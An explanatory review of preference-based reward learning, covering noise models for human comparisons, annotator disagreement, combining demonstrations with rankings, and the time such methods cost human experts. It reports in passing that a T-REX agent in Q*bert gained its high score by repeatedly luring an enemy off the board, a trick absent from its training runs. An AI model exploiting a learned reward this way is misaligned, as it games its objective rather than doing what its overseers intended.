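The evidence for the effect on mistakes is limited, because the published error curves compare two levels of distrust only for the most competent of the three simulated experts. The experiments also never tested a learner that trusted the expert too much because its $M$ was too low. If the learner assumes an $M$ of 0.25 and the expert makes a mistake on two runs that differ by 0.3, the learner permanently rules out her true weights. The results therefore show that too much distrust hurts learning, but not that a designer should set $M$ as low as possible.

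### Lapses of attention

The ridge model can't explain an expert who presses the wrong button when the right answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues made nearly the opposite assumption, that people have a constant chance of error that doesn't vanish however different the clips are. They assume that 10% of answers are random, and half of those will be right by luck:

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = 0.9 \cdot \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}} + 0.05.$$

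With the 10% assumption, the prediction stays between 0.05 and 0.95. Suppose the estimated reward is 10 higher for A than for B, and the expert picks B. Under the plain Bradley-Terry model, that answer has a loss of 10, and training may distort many other estimates to reduce it. Under the 10% assumption, the loss is about 3.

Christiano and colleagues didn't measure the 10%, and when they tested the method with individual parts removed, they didn't remove this one. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based learning, tested a related correction on a simulated walker, using an expert that made mistakes, and found only marginal gains. But that correction changed the target instead of the prediction, training the network to give the expert's choice a probability of 0.95. This discourages overconfidence but doesn't cap the loss from a wrong answer, which would still be about 9.5 in the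 example above.

Real experts probably make both kinds of mistake. In the e-puck lesson, even one of the researchers gave a wrong answer, and the comparison doesn't seem to have been very close.

### Ties and skipped questions

Some of the expert's mistakes can be avoided by not forcing her to choose. The e-puck's teacher could answer only "better" or "worse", so the robot received a preference between two bad runs even when the teacher had none. Christiano and colleagues let people prefer one clip, say that the two were equally good, or say that they couldn't compare them.

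The two answers have different effects on learning. If the expert says the clips are equal, the learner counts half a choice for each:

$$\text{loss} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln P(\text{A preferred}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln P(\text{B preferred}).$$

If the expert says two clips are equally good, the learner's loss is smallest when it gives each clip a probability of one half of being preferred, so her answer pulls their estimated rewards together. If she says she can't compare them, the learner discards the pair. Christiano and colleagues found that ties still provide significant information as long as they aren't too common.

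A recent drone experiment shows how often one annotator used these options. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) trained a small quadrotor to fly continuous vertical loops. Of 1,064 pairs of simulated 1.25-second clips, the sole annotator skipped 64 with "I can't tell" and called 76 of the rest ties. Forcing a choice would have added as many as 140 largely arbitrary answers, about 13% of the total.

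### How often people disagree

When the drone's annotator did choose a side, the choice matched the researchers' hand-written reward only 60.7% of the time, not much better than guessing. Yet the annotator had written that reward. Merk and colleagues conclude that the reward was at fault, because people judge a manoeuvre by its smoothness, timing and overall impression, which are hard to put into a formula. This is plausible, but some of the disagreement may be error. The learner selected many of the pairs because its reward networks made conflicting predictions about them, and such pairs are probably harder than average. The annotator also couldn't see everything the reward measured, such as abrupt motor commands. Repeating the questions a week later would help separate mistakes from real disagreement with the reward.

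*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* reports even less agreement. In two collections of human comparisons about a robotic hand manipulating a pen, 60% and 55% of the answers contradicted the benchmark's reward. The paper attributes its method's limited performance on these tasks to this disagreement, which it calls noise. But random answers would contradict the reward about half the time. Unless the excess over half is due to chance, people must have been judging by something that the reward ignores or even penalises.

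People also disagree with each other. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites earlier studies that found a disagreement rate of around 25%. It also reports that some learning methods lost up to 73% of their performance on particular datasets when up to 20% of the answers were wrong. *PrefMoE* (2026) describes pairs of robot runs for which one crowdworker preferred the first, another preferred the second, a third called them equal and a fourth gave no answer. Most learning methods fit a single reward function to all the answers, as if they came from one inconsistent person.

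One alternative is to estimate how far to trust each person. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives expert $k$ a reliability $\beta_k$, so that

$$P(\text{A preferred by expert } k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta_k (R_A - R_B)}}.$$

A positive $\beta_k$ means the expert is reliable, and zero means the answers are random. If $\beta_k$ is negative, the expert tends to pick the worse run, and the learner can use the answers by reversing them. But reversing the sign of every $\beta_k$ and every reward leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the answers alone aren't enough to identify the reliable experts. Identifying them requires some other reason to trust a particular expert or the majority. The paper's synthetic test had a known true ranking to check the result against. With the pen comparisons, reversing the answers would improve agreement with the benchmark's reward, but it would be wrong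 if people wanted something other than what that reward measures.

### Whether results with simulated experts hold for people

Many researchers still use programs in place of experts and add artificial mistakes to the programs' answers. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* takes five kinds of error from *B-Pref*. The simulated users sometimes answer at random, give too much weight to the end of a clip, choose the wrong clip, skip a question or call similar clips equal. These errors changed 16% of the answers in one test and 28% in another, and the paper's method mostly kept its advantage over the alternatives. The method groups users with similar preferences and pools their answers, which reduces the effect of individual mistakes. The paper leaves tests with real people to future work.

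When researchers have tried both people and programs as the expert, people's answers have often been somewhat less useful. In the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues often found that 100 human answers were about as useful as 60 from an error-free program. But in two of their tasks, people's answers differed from the true reward in a way that helped. On Ant, a four-legged robot, human answers worked significantly better than the program's, apparently because people were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. In the driving game Enduro, people tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and the learner did better than a standard one trained on the game's own score.

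In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) made a more careful comparison. They trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run. Fifty people judged every pair, and the majority decided the answer. The table gives each learner's return as a fraction of what a learner with the true reward achieved over the same period.

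| | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round, people | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| After the first round, program | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| After the last round, people | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| After the last round, program | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

In the first round, people and the program judged the same pairs of mostly random movements, and the people's answers led to better behaviour than the program's. This seems to contradict the idea that early runs are too bad to compare, but a single expert who has to choose one movement from every pair might do much worse. A majority vote among 50 people hides many individual mistakes, and they could also answer "cannot tell", which removed 27 of the 200 pairs.

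After the tenth and last round, the learner trained by people fell behind, especially at standing. Metcalf and colleagues think this is because people find it hard to compare runs that are all close to the target, a difficulty Akrour and colleagues had expected. Part of the gap may also exist because people had a different idea of the task. The "walk" the robot learned from them was actually a running gait, since both feet left the ground at once. Using only the pairs on which people agreed most strongly didn't meaningfully improve the learned behaviour, so disagreement among people probably doesn't explain the gap.

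## Combining expert demonstrations with comparisons

Comparisons are least useful at the start of training, when the expert has to choose between two bad runs. If she can perform the task even clumsily, a demonstration can shorten this stage, and her later comparisons can correct its mistakes. Someone can also compare the demonstrations themselves, and a learner can then infer what makes some better than others, even if none of them is good.

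### A demonstration as a starting point

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) present DemPref in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

1. The expert performs the task, usually once.
2. The learner uses her run to form a rough prior over her weights $w$.
3. The learner chooses a pair of runs by volume removal, and she picks the better one.
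4. The learner updates its probabilities with Bayes' rule and returns to step 3.

If $\Phi(\tau_i)$ lists the feature totals of her $i$-th demonstration, the prior after $n$ demonstrations is

$$P(w \mid \tau_1, \ldots, \tau_n) \propto \exp\Big(\beta \sum_{i=1}^{n} w \cdot \Phi(\tau_i)\Big), \qquad \lVert w \rVert \le 1.$$

The designer sets $\beta$ low if demonstrations are likely to be poor. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.02 and a demonstration has a total of 60 for speed and 10 for distance from obstacles. The learner then assigns $e^{0.02 \times 50}$, or about 2.7, times as much probability to an expert who cares only about speed as to one who cares only about distance. After three such demonstrations, the ratio is about 20.

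This formula simplifies the model of Ziebart and colleagues, which divides by a sum over all the runs the expert could have performed. DemPref leaves that sum out, so its prior depends on where each feature's scale begins. Adding 50 to the distance total of every possible run would not change the order of the runs under any weights, but it would lower the ratio from 2.7 to 1.

The shortcut still worked well in simulation, where a program with known weights supplied the demonstrations and answered the comparisons. One demonstration and 10 comparisons brought the learner as close to the true weights as 30 comparisons alone on a driving task, 35 on a lunar landing task and 20 on a reaching task with a robot arm. One demonstration replaced 10 to 25 comparisons. APRIL's results suggested a similar rate of about 15 answers per expert run, although on different tasks and by a different measure.

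More demonstrations didn't always help. Starting with three instead of one sped up learning on the lunar landing task, but on the driving task it helped only during the first ten comparisons. On the reaching task it slowed learning, though three were still better than none. Palan and colleagues explain that good demonstrations are harder to give with the arm, so extra ones made the learner more confident in the wrong weights. The formula adds to this problem by treating each demonstration as independent evidence, even though a person who struggles with the controls will probably make similar mistakes every time.

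The learner can also keep the demonstration as one of the options. The expert ranks it against two new runs, and her favorite takes its place in the next question. This resembles APRIL's comparison with the best run so far. When the demonstration was poor, ten of these questions were as effective as about 20 ordinary ones on the lunar landing task and far more effective than 25 on the driving task. Part of the gain may arise because each answer can carry more information. Three runs can be ranked in six ways, which allows up to 2.6 bits per answer instead of one.

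### Fifteen people and a robot arm

Palan and colleagues also asked 15 people to train a real Fetch arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person trained it twice. For Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, they steered the arm through five demonstrations with a keyboard. For DemPref, they gave one demonstration and answered 15 questions. The researchers chose these numbers because a simulated expert would have taught both learners about equally well with them.

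Real people judged that the arm did the task better when trained with DemPref than with inverse reinforcement learning, and they would rather use DemPref again (p = 0.02 for both). Many had trouble steering the arm, and inverse reinforcement learning learned only from their steering. The rewards it learned often gave too much weight to avoiding the block. In one test layout, where the block stood closer to the arm, the arm sometimes didn't try to reach the goal.

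However, people did not find DemPref significantly easier to use. The computer took about 45 seconds to prepare each question, which adds up to 11 minutes of waiting. The study shows that 15 comparisons were more useful than four extra demonstrations from people who were bad at demonstrating. But no group gave only comparisons, so the study can't show how much the remaining demonstration contributed.

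### Why demonstrations should come first

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) extends DemPref and chooses questions by information gain instead of volume removal. The paper argues that the learner should collect demonstrations before it asks any questions. The expert's demonstration is the same whenever she gives it, but the learner can adapt its questions to what it already knows. If the demonstration comes first, the learner can avoid asking about what it has already made clear.

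The paper presents this as a theorem. The proof is sound for a single question, or for a learner that plans its whole sequence of questions in advance. A learner that plans only one question ahead can end up with a worse sequence even when it starts with more information, so the proof needs a further assumption to cover that case. It also assumes that answering questions doesn't change how the expert would demonstrate, but someone who has watched 15 runs of an unfamiliar robot may well give a better demonstration.

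In simulations with 100 random reward functions on each of four tasks, putting the demonstration first was consistently but only slightly better. Leaving it out made a much larger difference, especially during the first few questions. The demonstration was the best run in a prepared set of 500,000 pairs, so these results show what a nearly perfect demonstrator could contribute. Whether the expert can give a decent demonstration at all probably matters more than the order.

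### Demonstrations as a guide to exploration

A year before DemPref, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added demonstrations to Christiano's method for a different reason. A learner that explores a hard game at random never reaches the interesting situations, so its clips give the expert nothing useful to compare. Ibarz and colleagues therefore trained the policy, before the first comparison, to imitate a professional game tester who had played each game three to nine times. The tester's play stayed in the training data, and the learner continued to imitate it while learning a reward from comparisons of 1.7-second clips.

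In most experiments, a program with access to the game's score answered between 1,133 and 6,800 comparisons. Demonstrations helped greatly in four of the nine games. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the learner made no progress from comparisons alone. In Q\*bert, about 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations led to better play than 6,800 without them. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically one play of the game, improved performance significantly, and half of them worked about as well as all of them.

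In Enduro, a driving game, demonstrations lowered the learner's score. With 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations, the learner reached about 1,600 points, but with demonstrations it reached only about 1,200, because it was still partly imitating the tester, a weaker player who averaged 641. Ibarz and colleagues tried phasing out the imitation during training. This improved the result in Enduro but worsened it in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the learner still needed the guidance.

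They also generated extra comparisons automatically, by assuming that any clip of the tester was better than any clip of the learner early in training. This took no human time and helped in games that are hard to explore. But it hurt performance in Breakout, because the tester never used the game's best strategy, digging a tunnel through the wall and bouncing the ball around behind it.

### Learning from a ranking of imperfect runs

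A learner that imitates the tester is limited by the tester's mistakes. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) tried to remove this limit with T-REX, described in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. T-REX requires several runs of different quality, ranked from worst to best. The learner fits a neural reward network to the ranking, then maximises that reward with ordinary reinforcement learning, without asking the tester any more questions.

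Suppose three runs of a robot cover 2, 4 and 6 metres in the same time, and someone ranks the longer runs higher. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which all three runs are close to optimal, so going farther earns little extra reward. A reward fitted to the ranking may instead give one point per metre, in which case a 20-metre run would score much higher than any of the three.

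Twelve ranked runs provide only 66 pairs, too few to train a neural network, so T-REX cuts thousands of pairs of short clips from them and assumes that the clip from the higher-ranked run is better. For most Atari games, Brown and colleagues used 6,000 pairs of clips, each 50 to 100 observations long. Many of these labels are wrong, since part of a good run can be worse than part of a bad one, but the errors partly cancel out. The expert can judge whole runs, whose outcomes she can see, while the learner still gets the many small examples that Christiano's method has to collect from people. In Atari, the clip from the better run never starts earlier than the clip from the worse one, because otherwise the learner might compare the opening of a good game with a late stage of a bad one.

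The runs came from partly trained learners, and in the main tests the true score determined the ranking. T-REX beat the best of the 12 runs it learned from in seven of eight games. The table shows five of these games, with the best result from three rounds of training.

| Game | Best run in the ranking | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
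| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |

A large gain in score doesn't prove that the system learned the goal. In Q\*bert, the learned reward was a poor predictor of the scores of better runs, and the high score came from repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appeared in none of the 12 runs.

Rankings by people were less reliable. Brown and colleagues showed crowdworkers every pair of runs, collected six answers per pair and used the majority's choice. Between 59% and 88% of these choices agreed with the true scores, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best run in five of the eight games, but it scored almost nothing in Enduro, where agreement was lowest.

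Nobody has to compare the runs if they come from a learner that is gradually improving. Later runs tend to be better, so their order can serve as the ranking. Using only this order, T-REX beat the best run it was given at every level of quality tested on the simulated Hopper and HalfCheetah robots.

### When extrapolation fails

If the better runs in the example had also lasted longer, a reward for every second would explain the ranking just as well as a reward for every metre. The ranking alone can't determine which reward the learner should apply beyond the runs it has seen. Something like this happened in Pong, where T-REX learned a reward that favoured long games that neither side clearly won.

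T-REX also failed on tasks with several aims. With runs by novice human players, it beat the best player in three of five games but scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice scored 2,600. In that game and in Hero, the player must find a way through a maze while collecting things and avoiding dangers. On Ant, the four-legged robot, the best run in one set covered about 55 metres, while T-REX covered only 7.

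*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) tries to detect such failures. Its method, Bayesian Reward Extrapolation, estimates a probability for every candidate reward instead of choosing one. It first trains a network to describe each game screen with 64 features, then freezes the network and treats the reward as a weighted sum of the features. The posterior probability of a set of weights $w$ is proportional to its prior probability times the Bradley-Terry probability of every preference in the ranking. The learner adds up the features of each run once and then needs only simple arithmetic to test a new $w$. With 66 comparisons, a laptop drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning has to solve a reinforcement learning problem for each sample, which would take more than ten hours on an Atari game.

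To evaluate a policy, the learner multiplies the policy's average feature totals by each sampled $w$. This gives a range of predicted returns, and the paper uses the lowest 5% as a warning. The left half of the table shows three policies for Breakout, including one that never releases the ball and so never loses or scores.

| Policy | True score | Predicted return | 5% limit | Predicted return, new ranking | 5% limit, new ranking |
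|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly trained player | 41 | 14 | 6 | 26 | 17 |
| Never releases the ball | 0 | 41 | 1 | −5 | −14 |
| Trained on the learned reward | 401 | 98 | −370 | 607 | 289 |

The average prediction for doing nothing was almost three times that for the partly trained player, although the low 5% limit was some warning. But the limit was far lower for the best policy. It evidently measures how much a policy differs from the runs in the ranking, so it is useful for choosing what to ask about next but is a poor basis for rejecting policies. When the researchers added one run from each of the two unfamiliar policies to the ranking, the predictions were in the right order, as the right half of the table shows. Adding both runs to a ranking of 12 takes at most 25 further comparisons.

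### What the expert has to supply

The methods differ in how good the demonstrations must be and in how many comparisons they need.

| Method | Demonstrations | Quality needed | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| DemPref | 1 | roughly right | 15 in the user study |
| Ibarz and colleagues | 3 to 9 games | good, or the learner suffers | 1,133 to 6,800, of short clips |
| T-REX and its Bayesian version | 12 in Atari | varied, and all may be poor | up to 66, of whole runs |

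The 66 comparisons can hide a lot of work. With six crowdworkers per pair, they become at least 396 judgements of whole games.

A ranking method doesn't depend on what the demonstrators were trying to do, so one group of people can perform the task and another can judge. This suits an expert who can recognise good work but not produce it. DemPref, by contrast, treats the demonstration as evidence about the judge's own weights. If somebody else performs it, the prior reflects that person's goal, and the comparisons have to correct it. Basu's study of drivers found that even people's own driving can differ from what they want.

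In some tests, Ibarz and colleagues used different people for the demonstrations and the comparisons, and they conveyed different goals. The tester who demonstrated Montezuma's Revenge played for points. The contractors who compared clips disliked seeing the character die, although the game's score doesn't penalise dying, and the learner became passive. Mistaken answers also contributed to the poor result.

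### How to divide the effort

The best mix of demonstrations and comparisons depends on what the learner lacks. Ibarz and colleagues measured both in human time, counting 750 comparisons as an hour. The demonstrations for Montezuma's Revenge took 20 minutes, as long as 250 comparisons. Without them, 6,800 comparisons, or nine hours of work, achieved nothing. In Enduro, 47 minutes of demonstrations made the result worse. Across all nine games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play, not counting the years the demonstrator spent becoming a good player.

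Small grid worlds allow a more direct comparison, because Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning is practical there. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* found that inverse reinforcement learning did significantly better than the ranking method when both had more than five optimal demonstrations. When the demonstrations were flawed but ranked, the ranking method always did better. With more than five of these, it did about as well as inverse reinforcement learning did with the same number of optimal ones. Ranking attempts is therefore worth the time when the expert is mediocre at the task, since an expert who performs it well can just demonstrate it.

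An expert who supervises a robot can provide demonstrations and comparisons at once. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026), the robot acts until the expert takes over, and her actions after that serve as a demonstration. The learner also infers comparisons by assuming that the stretch of the robot's behaviour just before she took over was worse than a stretch she let pass.

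That inference can go wrong if her attention varies, since a distracted expert may let a bad stretch pass. She therefore reports afterwards roughly how late she stepped in. The learner compares a stretch that made her step in with one she let pass only if she was at least as tolerant during the first. In simulated driving and humanoid tasks, the method reduced crashes without making the robot worse at its task. A cost function trained on the inferred comparisons alone could perform poorly, so Zhu and colleagues also trained it on the expert's own actions with random errors added, so that it learned to assign a higher cost to larger errors.

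## What each method costs the expert

An expert who supervises a robot with the method of Zhu and colleagues may never answer a comparison question, but she has to watch the robot the whole time it is running. Counting questions would put her effort at zero. The count also misleads when she does answer comparisons, because one question may show her two clips of a second each and another a bicycle ride of several minutes. A rough formula for her time is

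$$T = S + n(v + d) + r(v + d).$$

- $S$ is the setup, such as learning the task, reading instructions or giving a demonstration.
- $n$ is the number of questions the learner would need if she never made a mistake.
- $v$ is the time she spends watching for each question.
- $d$ is the time she then needs to decide.
- $r$ is the number of extra questions that make up for her mistakes.

If each wrong answer cancels one right answer, an expert who is wrong 10% of the time needs to give 125 answers to be as useful as 100 correct ones, so $r$ is 25. Real values may be higher. In the Atari games, 100 human answers were often about as useful as 60 from an error-free program. That would make $r$ 40 for an $n$ of 60, although mistakes were probably not the only reason for the difference.

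### Whole runs against short clips

In 2014, Akrour and colleagues compared their whole-run method with the short clips of Wilson and colleagues by counting how many answers each needed from the expert on two balancing problems. Whole runs needed fewer on both, with 2 against about 15 on cart-pole and 15 against about 20 on the bicycle. The comparison comes out differently when measured by how much behaviour the expert has to watch.

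| | Answers | Steps the expert watches |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, whole runs | 2 | up to 9,000 |
| Cart-pole, clips | about 15 | 600 |
| Bicycle, whole runs, all falling early | 15 | up to 4,800 |
| Bicycle, whole runs, one staying up | 15 | up to 34,500 |
| Bicycle, clips | about 20 | 12,000 |

On cart-pole, the expert watches three runs to give two answers, because she compares each new run with the best one so far. Each run lasts up to 3,000 steps, so she may watch as many as 9,000. The 15 clip questions each show her two 20-step clips, or 600 steps in all (300 if clips are 10 steps long, as the text of the 2012 paper says). The simulated expert in the 2014 test preferred the longer run, so runs evidently ended when the pole fell, and the three runs may total far fewer than 9,000 steps. They require less viewing than the clips only if they average under 200 steps.

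In the bicycle task, how much the expert has to watch depends almost entirely on how many rides succeed. Fifteen answers require 16 runs of up to 30,000 steps each, or up to 480,000 steps in total, but failed rides tended to end within 300 steps. If all 16 rides fail early, the expert watches less than she would with clips, whereas a single successful ride is longer than all the clips put together.

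If 300 steps of riding last three seconds, and the expert needs another three seconds for each decision, the clips take her three minutes. The whole runs take about a minute and a half if every ride fails and six and a half minutes if one succeeds. She could avoid most of that extra time by stopping a ride once it is clearly steady. With a limit of 1,000 steps, the whole runs would take less viewing than the clips even if one ride succeeded.

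The two sets of results also come from different versions of the problems and different setups, and the number of answers doesn't reflect these differences. The 2014 cart-pole had two state variables, the pole's angle and its speed, while the 2012 version had four. Before the first question on cart-pole, the 2014 learner had 33,000 recorded steps from which to estimate how the pole moves, and nine features describing regions of its motion. The 2012 learner had a simulator and a suitable distribution of starting states.

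Both experts were programs, so nobody measured $v$ or $d$ for either method. Zhu and colleagues observe that most research on human preferences in robotics still uses a reward function in place of people, because using people is too expensive. This makes it hard to learn how much effort the methods require from a human expert.

### Seven hundred answers in under an hour

Christiano and colleagues recorded human time in 2017. In their method, people compare clips of one to two seconds from the policy's runs, and the learner fits its reward networks to their answers. Meanwhile, the policy keeps training on the estimated reward. The learner normally puts the estimates of three networks on the same scale and averages them. For each network, it sets aside about 37% of the answers to check whether the network has merely memorised the rest. The questions come less often as training continues, and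 on the simulated robots the rate falls to half its initial value after two million steps. This schedule gives the learner a reasonable reward estimate early on and still lets it correct that estimate when the policy reaches new situations.

Contractors answered 700 questions for most of the eight simulated robot tasks and 5,500 for each of seven Atari games. An average answer took them three to five seconds, and the experiments took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. These figures roughly agree. At that pace, 700 answers take 35 to 58 minutes, and 5,500 answers fit into five hours only if they average no more than about 3.3 seconds. The contractors could answer with the arrow keys, which probably saved a noticeable fraction of the time per answer.

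With 700 human answers, the robots did nearly as well on most tasks as with the true reward. The learner improved substantially on most Atari games, but often didn't match a learner that saw the score. In a 50-million-step Atari run, people watched 5,500 pairs containing 275,000 steps, or about half a percent of the run.

The five hours don't include all of the setup. The Atari contractors first had to play each game for five minutes, because short clips often don't show what a game is about. Someone also had to write rules for judging. For Hopper, contractors were to prefer the robot whose centre moved further to the right, and to use height as a tiebreaker. For a robot arm reaching for a target, they were to prefer staying at a middling distance throughout over being near for a while and then far away. Writing rules this precise is close to writing a reward function. The backflip needed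 no such rules because the researchers knew what they wanted and made the comparisons themselves.

The expert's time may also be spread over a much longer period. An Atari run took about a day and needed answers throughout, so contractors signed up for time slots. In the Hopper task, one contractor made the robot's progress irregular by departing from the usual schedule.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers, which take about five hours, cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. They concluded that reducing the number of answers further would bring diminishing returns. That is reasonable for simple judgments, such as whether a submarine in a video game has shot a fish. But if the expert is a doctor whose time costs $150 an hour, the same five hours cost $750, or 30 times as much as the computing, and asking fewer questions would be very valuable.

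### A hundred times the answers for ten times the time?

Christiano and colleagues estimate that they needed about 100 times as many comparisons as Akrour's experiments, but less than ten times as much human time. If so, each comparison of whole runs in Akrour's experiments took more than ten times as long as a comparison of clips. A clip comparison took three to five seconds, so a comparison of whole runs would have taken more than 30 to 50 seconds.

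This estimate would fit some of the earlier experiments but not others. In the bicycle task, with the assumptions above, an answer takes about 26 seconds on average if one ride succeeds and 46 seconds if two do. The cancer treatments in APRIL lasted only 12 steps, so a person could compare two of them at a glance on a chart. Fifteen such answers might take a minute or two, and 700 clip comparisons would then take at least 17 times as long.

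The total times lead to a similar conclusion. Comparing clips of a simulated robot took an hour, which is less than ten times what the earlier expert spent only if she spent more than six minutes. That is plausible for the bicycle. An Atari game took five hours, so she would need to have spent more than half an hour, which would require several full-length rides. Programs gave most of the earlier answers, so the human time can only be estimated.

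The claim is still a useful warning against comparing methods by their number of questions. But it can't establish that clips take less of the expert's effort for the same task, because the tasks were so different. The earlier continuous problems had at most four state variables, while Christiano and colleagues describe their robot tasks as having dozens of degrees of freedom, and their Atari learner worked from images.

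### What people report about the effort

Three to five seconds per answer is unusually fast. In *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), people compared pairs of vibrations to find the ones they liked. Forty comparisons took 12 minutes and 43 seconds on average, or about 19 seconds each, partly because people could replay the signals. They reported a low workload, averaging 3.7 on the NASA-TLX questionnaire, which the researchers scored from 0 to 20.

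Comparisons were far harder for the participants in Shankar, Ding and Gao's *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026). Ten adults with partial or complete paralysis watched recordings of a wheeled robot fetching things in a kitchen. The researchers wanted to know how fast the robot should move, how often it should announce what it was doing and how much distance it should keep. Each participant expressed these preferences in three ways, in varying order.

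| Method | Average time | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire with fixed options | 4 min 10 s | all |
| Comparisons of every pair | 30 min (time limit) | about 41 of 153 |
| Spoken or typed comments | 6 min 16 s | all |

At about 44 seconds per comparison, all 153 would have taken nearly two hours. Participants reported a higher workload for comparisons than for comments on every part of the NASA-TLX. One person found the comparisons so tiring that, according to Shankar and colleagues, commenting then seemed harder too.

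This is strong evidence against asking people with paralysis to judge every pair, but an active method would never ask them to. The study didn't test an active method, so we can't tell from it how tiring 15 well-chosen comparisons would be. The researchers also didn't compare how good the resulting behaviour was across the three methods, partly because nobody finished the comparisons. The questionnaire was the fastest method, but it worked because someone had already reduced the problem to three settings with a few levels each, which isn't possible for a backflip.

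How a learner chooses its questions may affect the expert's workload as well as the number of answers. In the user study for *CRED*, the median workload was 1.8 with the paper's method and 2.3 and 2.7 with the two alternatives. The lower median is encouraging, but these differences are smaller than the spread among people using the paper's method.

There is less evidence on whether people would rather demonstrate or compare. In the DemPref study, participants preferred combining demonstrations with comparisons to giving demonstrations alone, but didn't find it significantly easier. Bıyık and colleagues report that several of these participants complained about waiting for questions, and one found the questions hard to understand. The formula above leaves out waiting time, which should be included when the learner is slow to produce questions.

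In the 2022 study *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, each participant gave 25 demonstrations and then 25 comparisons in a session of about 45 minutes. That is just under a minute per item, including instructions, but the total doesn't show which kind took longer. Asking participants afterwards which kind they found more tiring wouldn't have been a fair test either, because the demonstrations came first and were given under time pressure.

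### Getting more from each viewing

If watching takes most of the expert's time, it makes sense to ask her for more than one bit of information after each viewing. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), people watched two whole runs and compared them separately on several qualities, such as speed, smoothness and hygiene. On one task, moving toast from a tray to a plate, they named the qualities themselves. An overall preference would have been awkward to give when one robot touched the toast with its gripper and the other used the spatula but dropped the toast.

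The 295 pairs of toast runs produced 1,477 answers, or about five per pair, under 41 labels. Each answer took a little over half as long as an overall preference. Five answers about a pair therefore took about 2.7 times as long as one overall preference, so the expert saves time only if the learner can learn from fewer pairs.

Asking the expert about separate qualities can apparently produce a better robot in less of her time. Torne and colleagues also trained a robot on 1,492 overall preferences about toast runs, which by the same estimate took nearly twice as long to collect. That robot succeeded in 10% of its attempts, while the robot trained on separate qualities succeeded in 70%. Averaged over four real tasks, the success rates were 34% with overall preferences and 75% with separate qualities. Each robot made only 20 attempts per task, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.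 The expert has somewhat more to think about, because she must decide which qualities matter. Someone also has to choose how much of each quality to request when the robot is used.

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that lets users compare whole groups of clips. It arranges the clips in a tree, with similar movements on neighbouring branches, and the user can pick two branches and say which is better. In an evaluation with expert users, this produced 87% more preferences than comparing pairs. These preferences are less useful than the same number of separate answers, because clips within a group resemble each other and one misjudgement affects them all. But in simulated tests on six robot tasks, the final policies still earned 69% more reward than with pairwise comparison.

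Another approach is to tell the expert what to look at. A person who teaches a robot to carry coffee may keep it away from the laptop but forget about the distance to people. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use an earlier method to detect such neglected features in her demonstrations. The learner then starts with no opinion about their weights, chooses questions about them and asks her to concentrate on them. Its model of her answer is

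$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\sum_l \beta_l\, w_l\,(\phi_l(A) - \phi_l(B))\right)},$$

where $\beta_l$ is her attention to feature $l$. The learner sets it to zero for every feature it didn't mention. In simulation, starting without an opinion on the neglected features improved results by up to 31% when there were few questions. In a user study, this change and the explanations each helped, and they helped more together. The risk is that people may not follow the request. If the expert rejects a run because the cup nearly hits the laptop, the learner will blame the distance to people.

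### Ranked lists

An expert could also rank several runs at once. A ranking of four contains up to 4.6 bits and a ranking of five 6.9. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings, treats a ranking as a series of choices: first the best of all the runs, then the best of those left, and so on. If runs with total rewards $R_1, \ldots, R_K$ are in order from best to worst, the probability of that ranking is

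$$P = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{R_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{R_j}}.$$

If three runs have rewards 2, 1 and 0, the expert picks the best first with probability 0.67 and then the better of the other two with probability 0.73, so she ranks all three correctly 49% of the time.

People have to watch every run they rank, and may find it hard to rank several that differ only slightly. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) therefore used GPT-5.6 Luna, a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to do the ranking instead. It ranked three, four or five images of a simulated robot arm by how close the task was to completion. The table shows how often the trained robots succeeded.

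| Task | Pairs | Best list length | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 89% | 86% (four images) | 86% |
| Close a door | 39% | 54% (five images) | 100% |
| Press a button | 38% | 41% (four images) | 88% |

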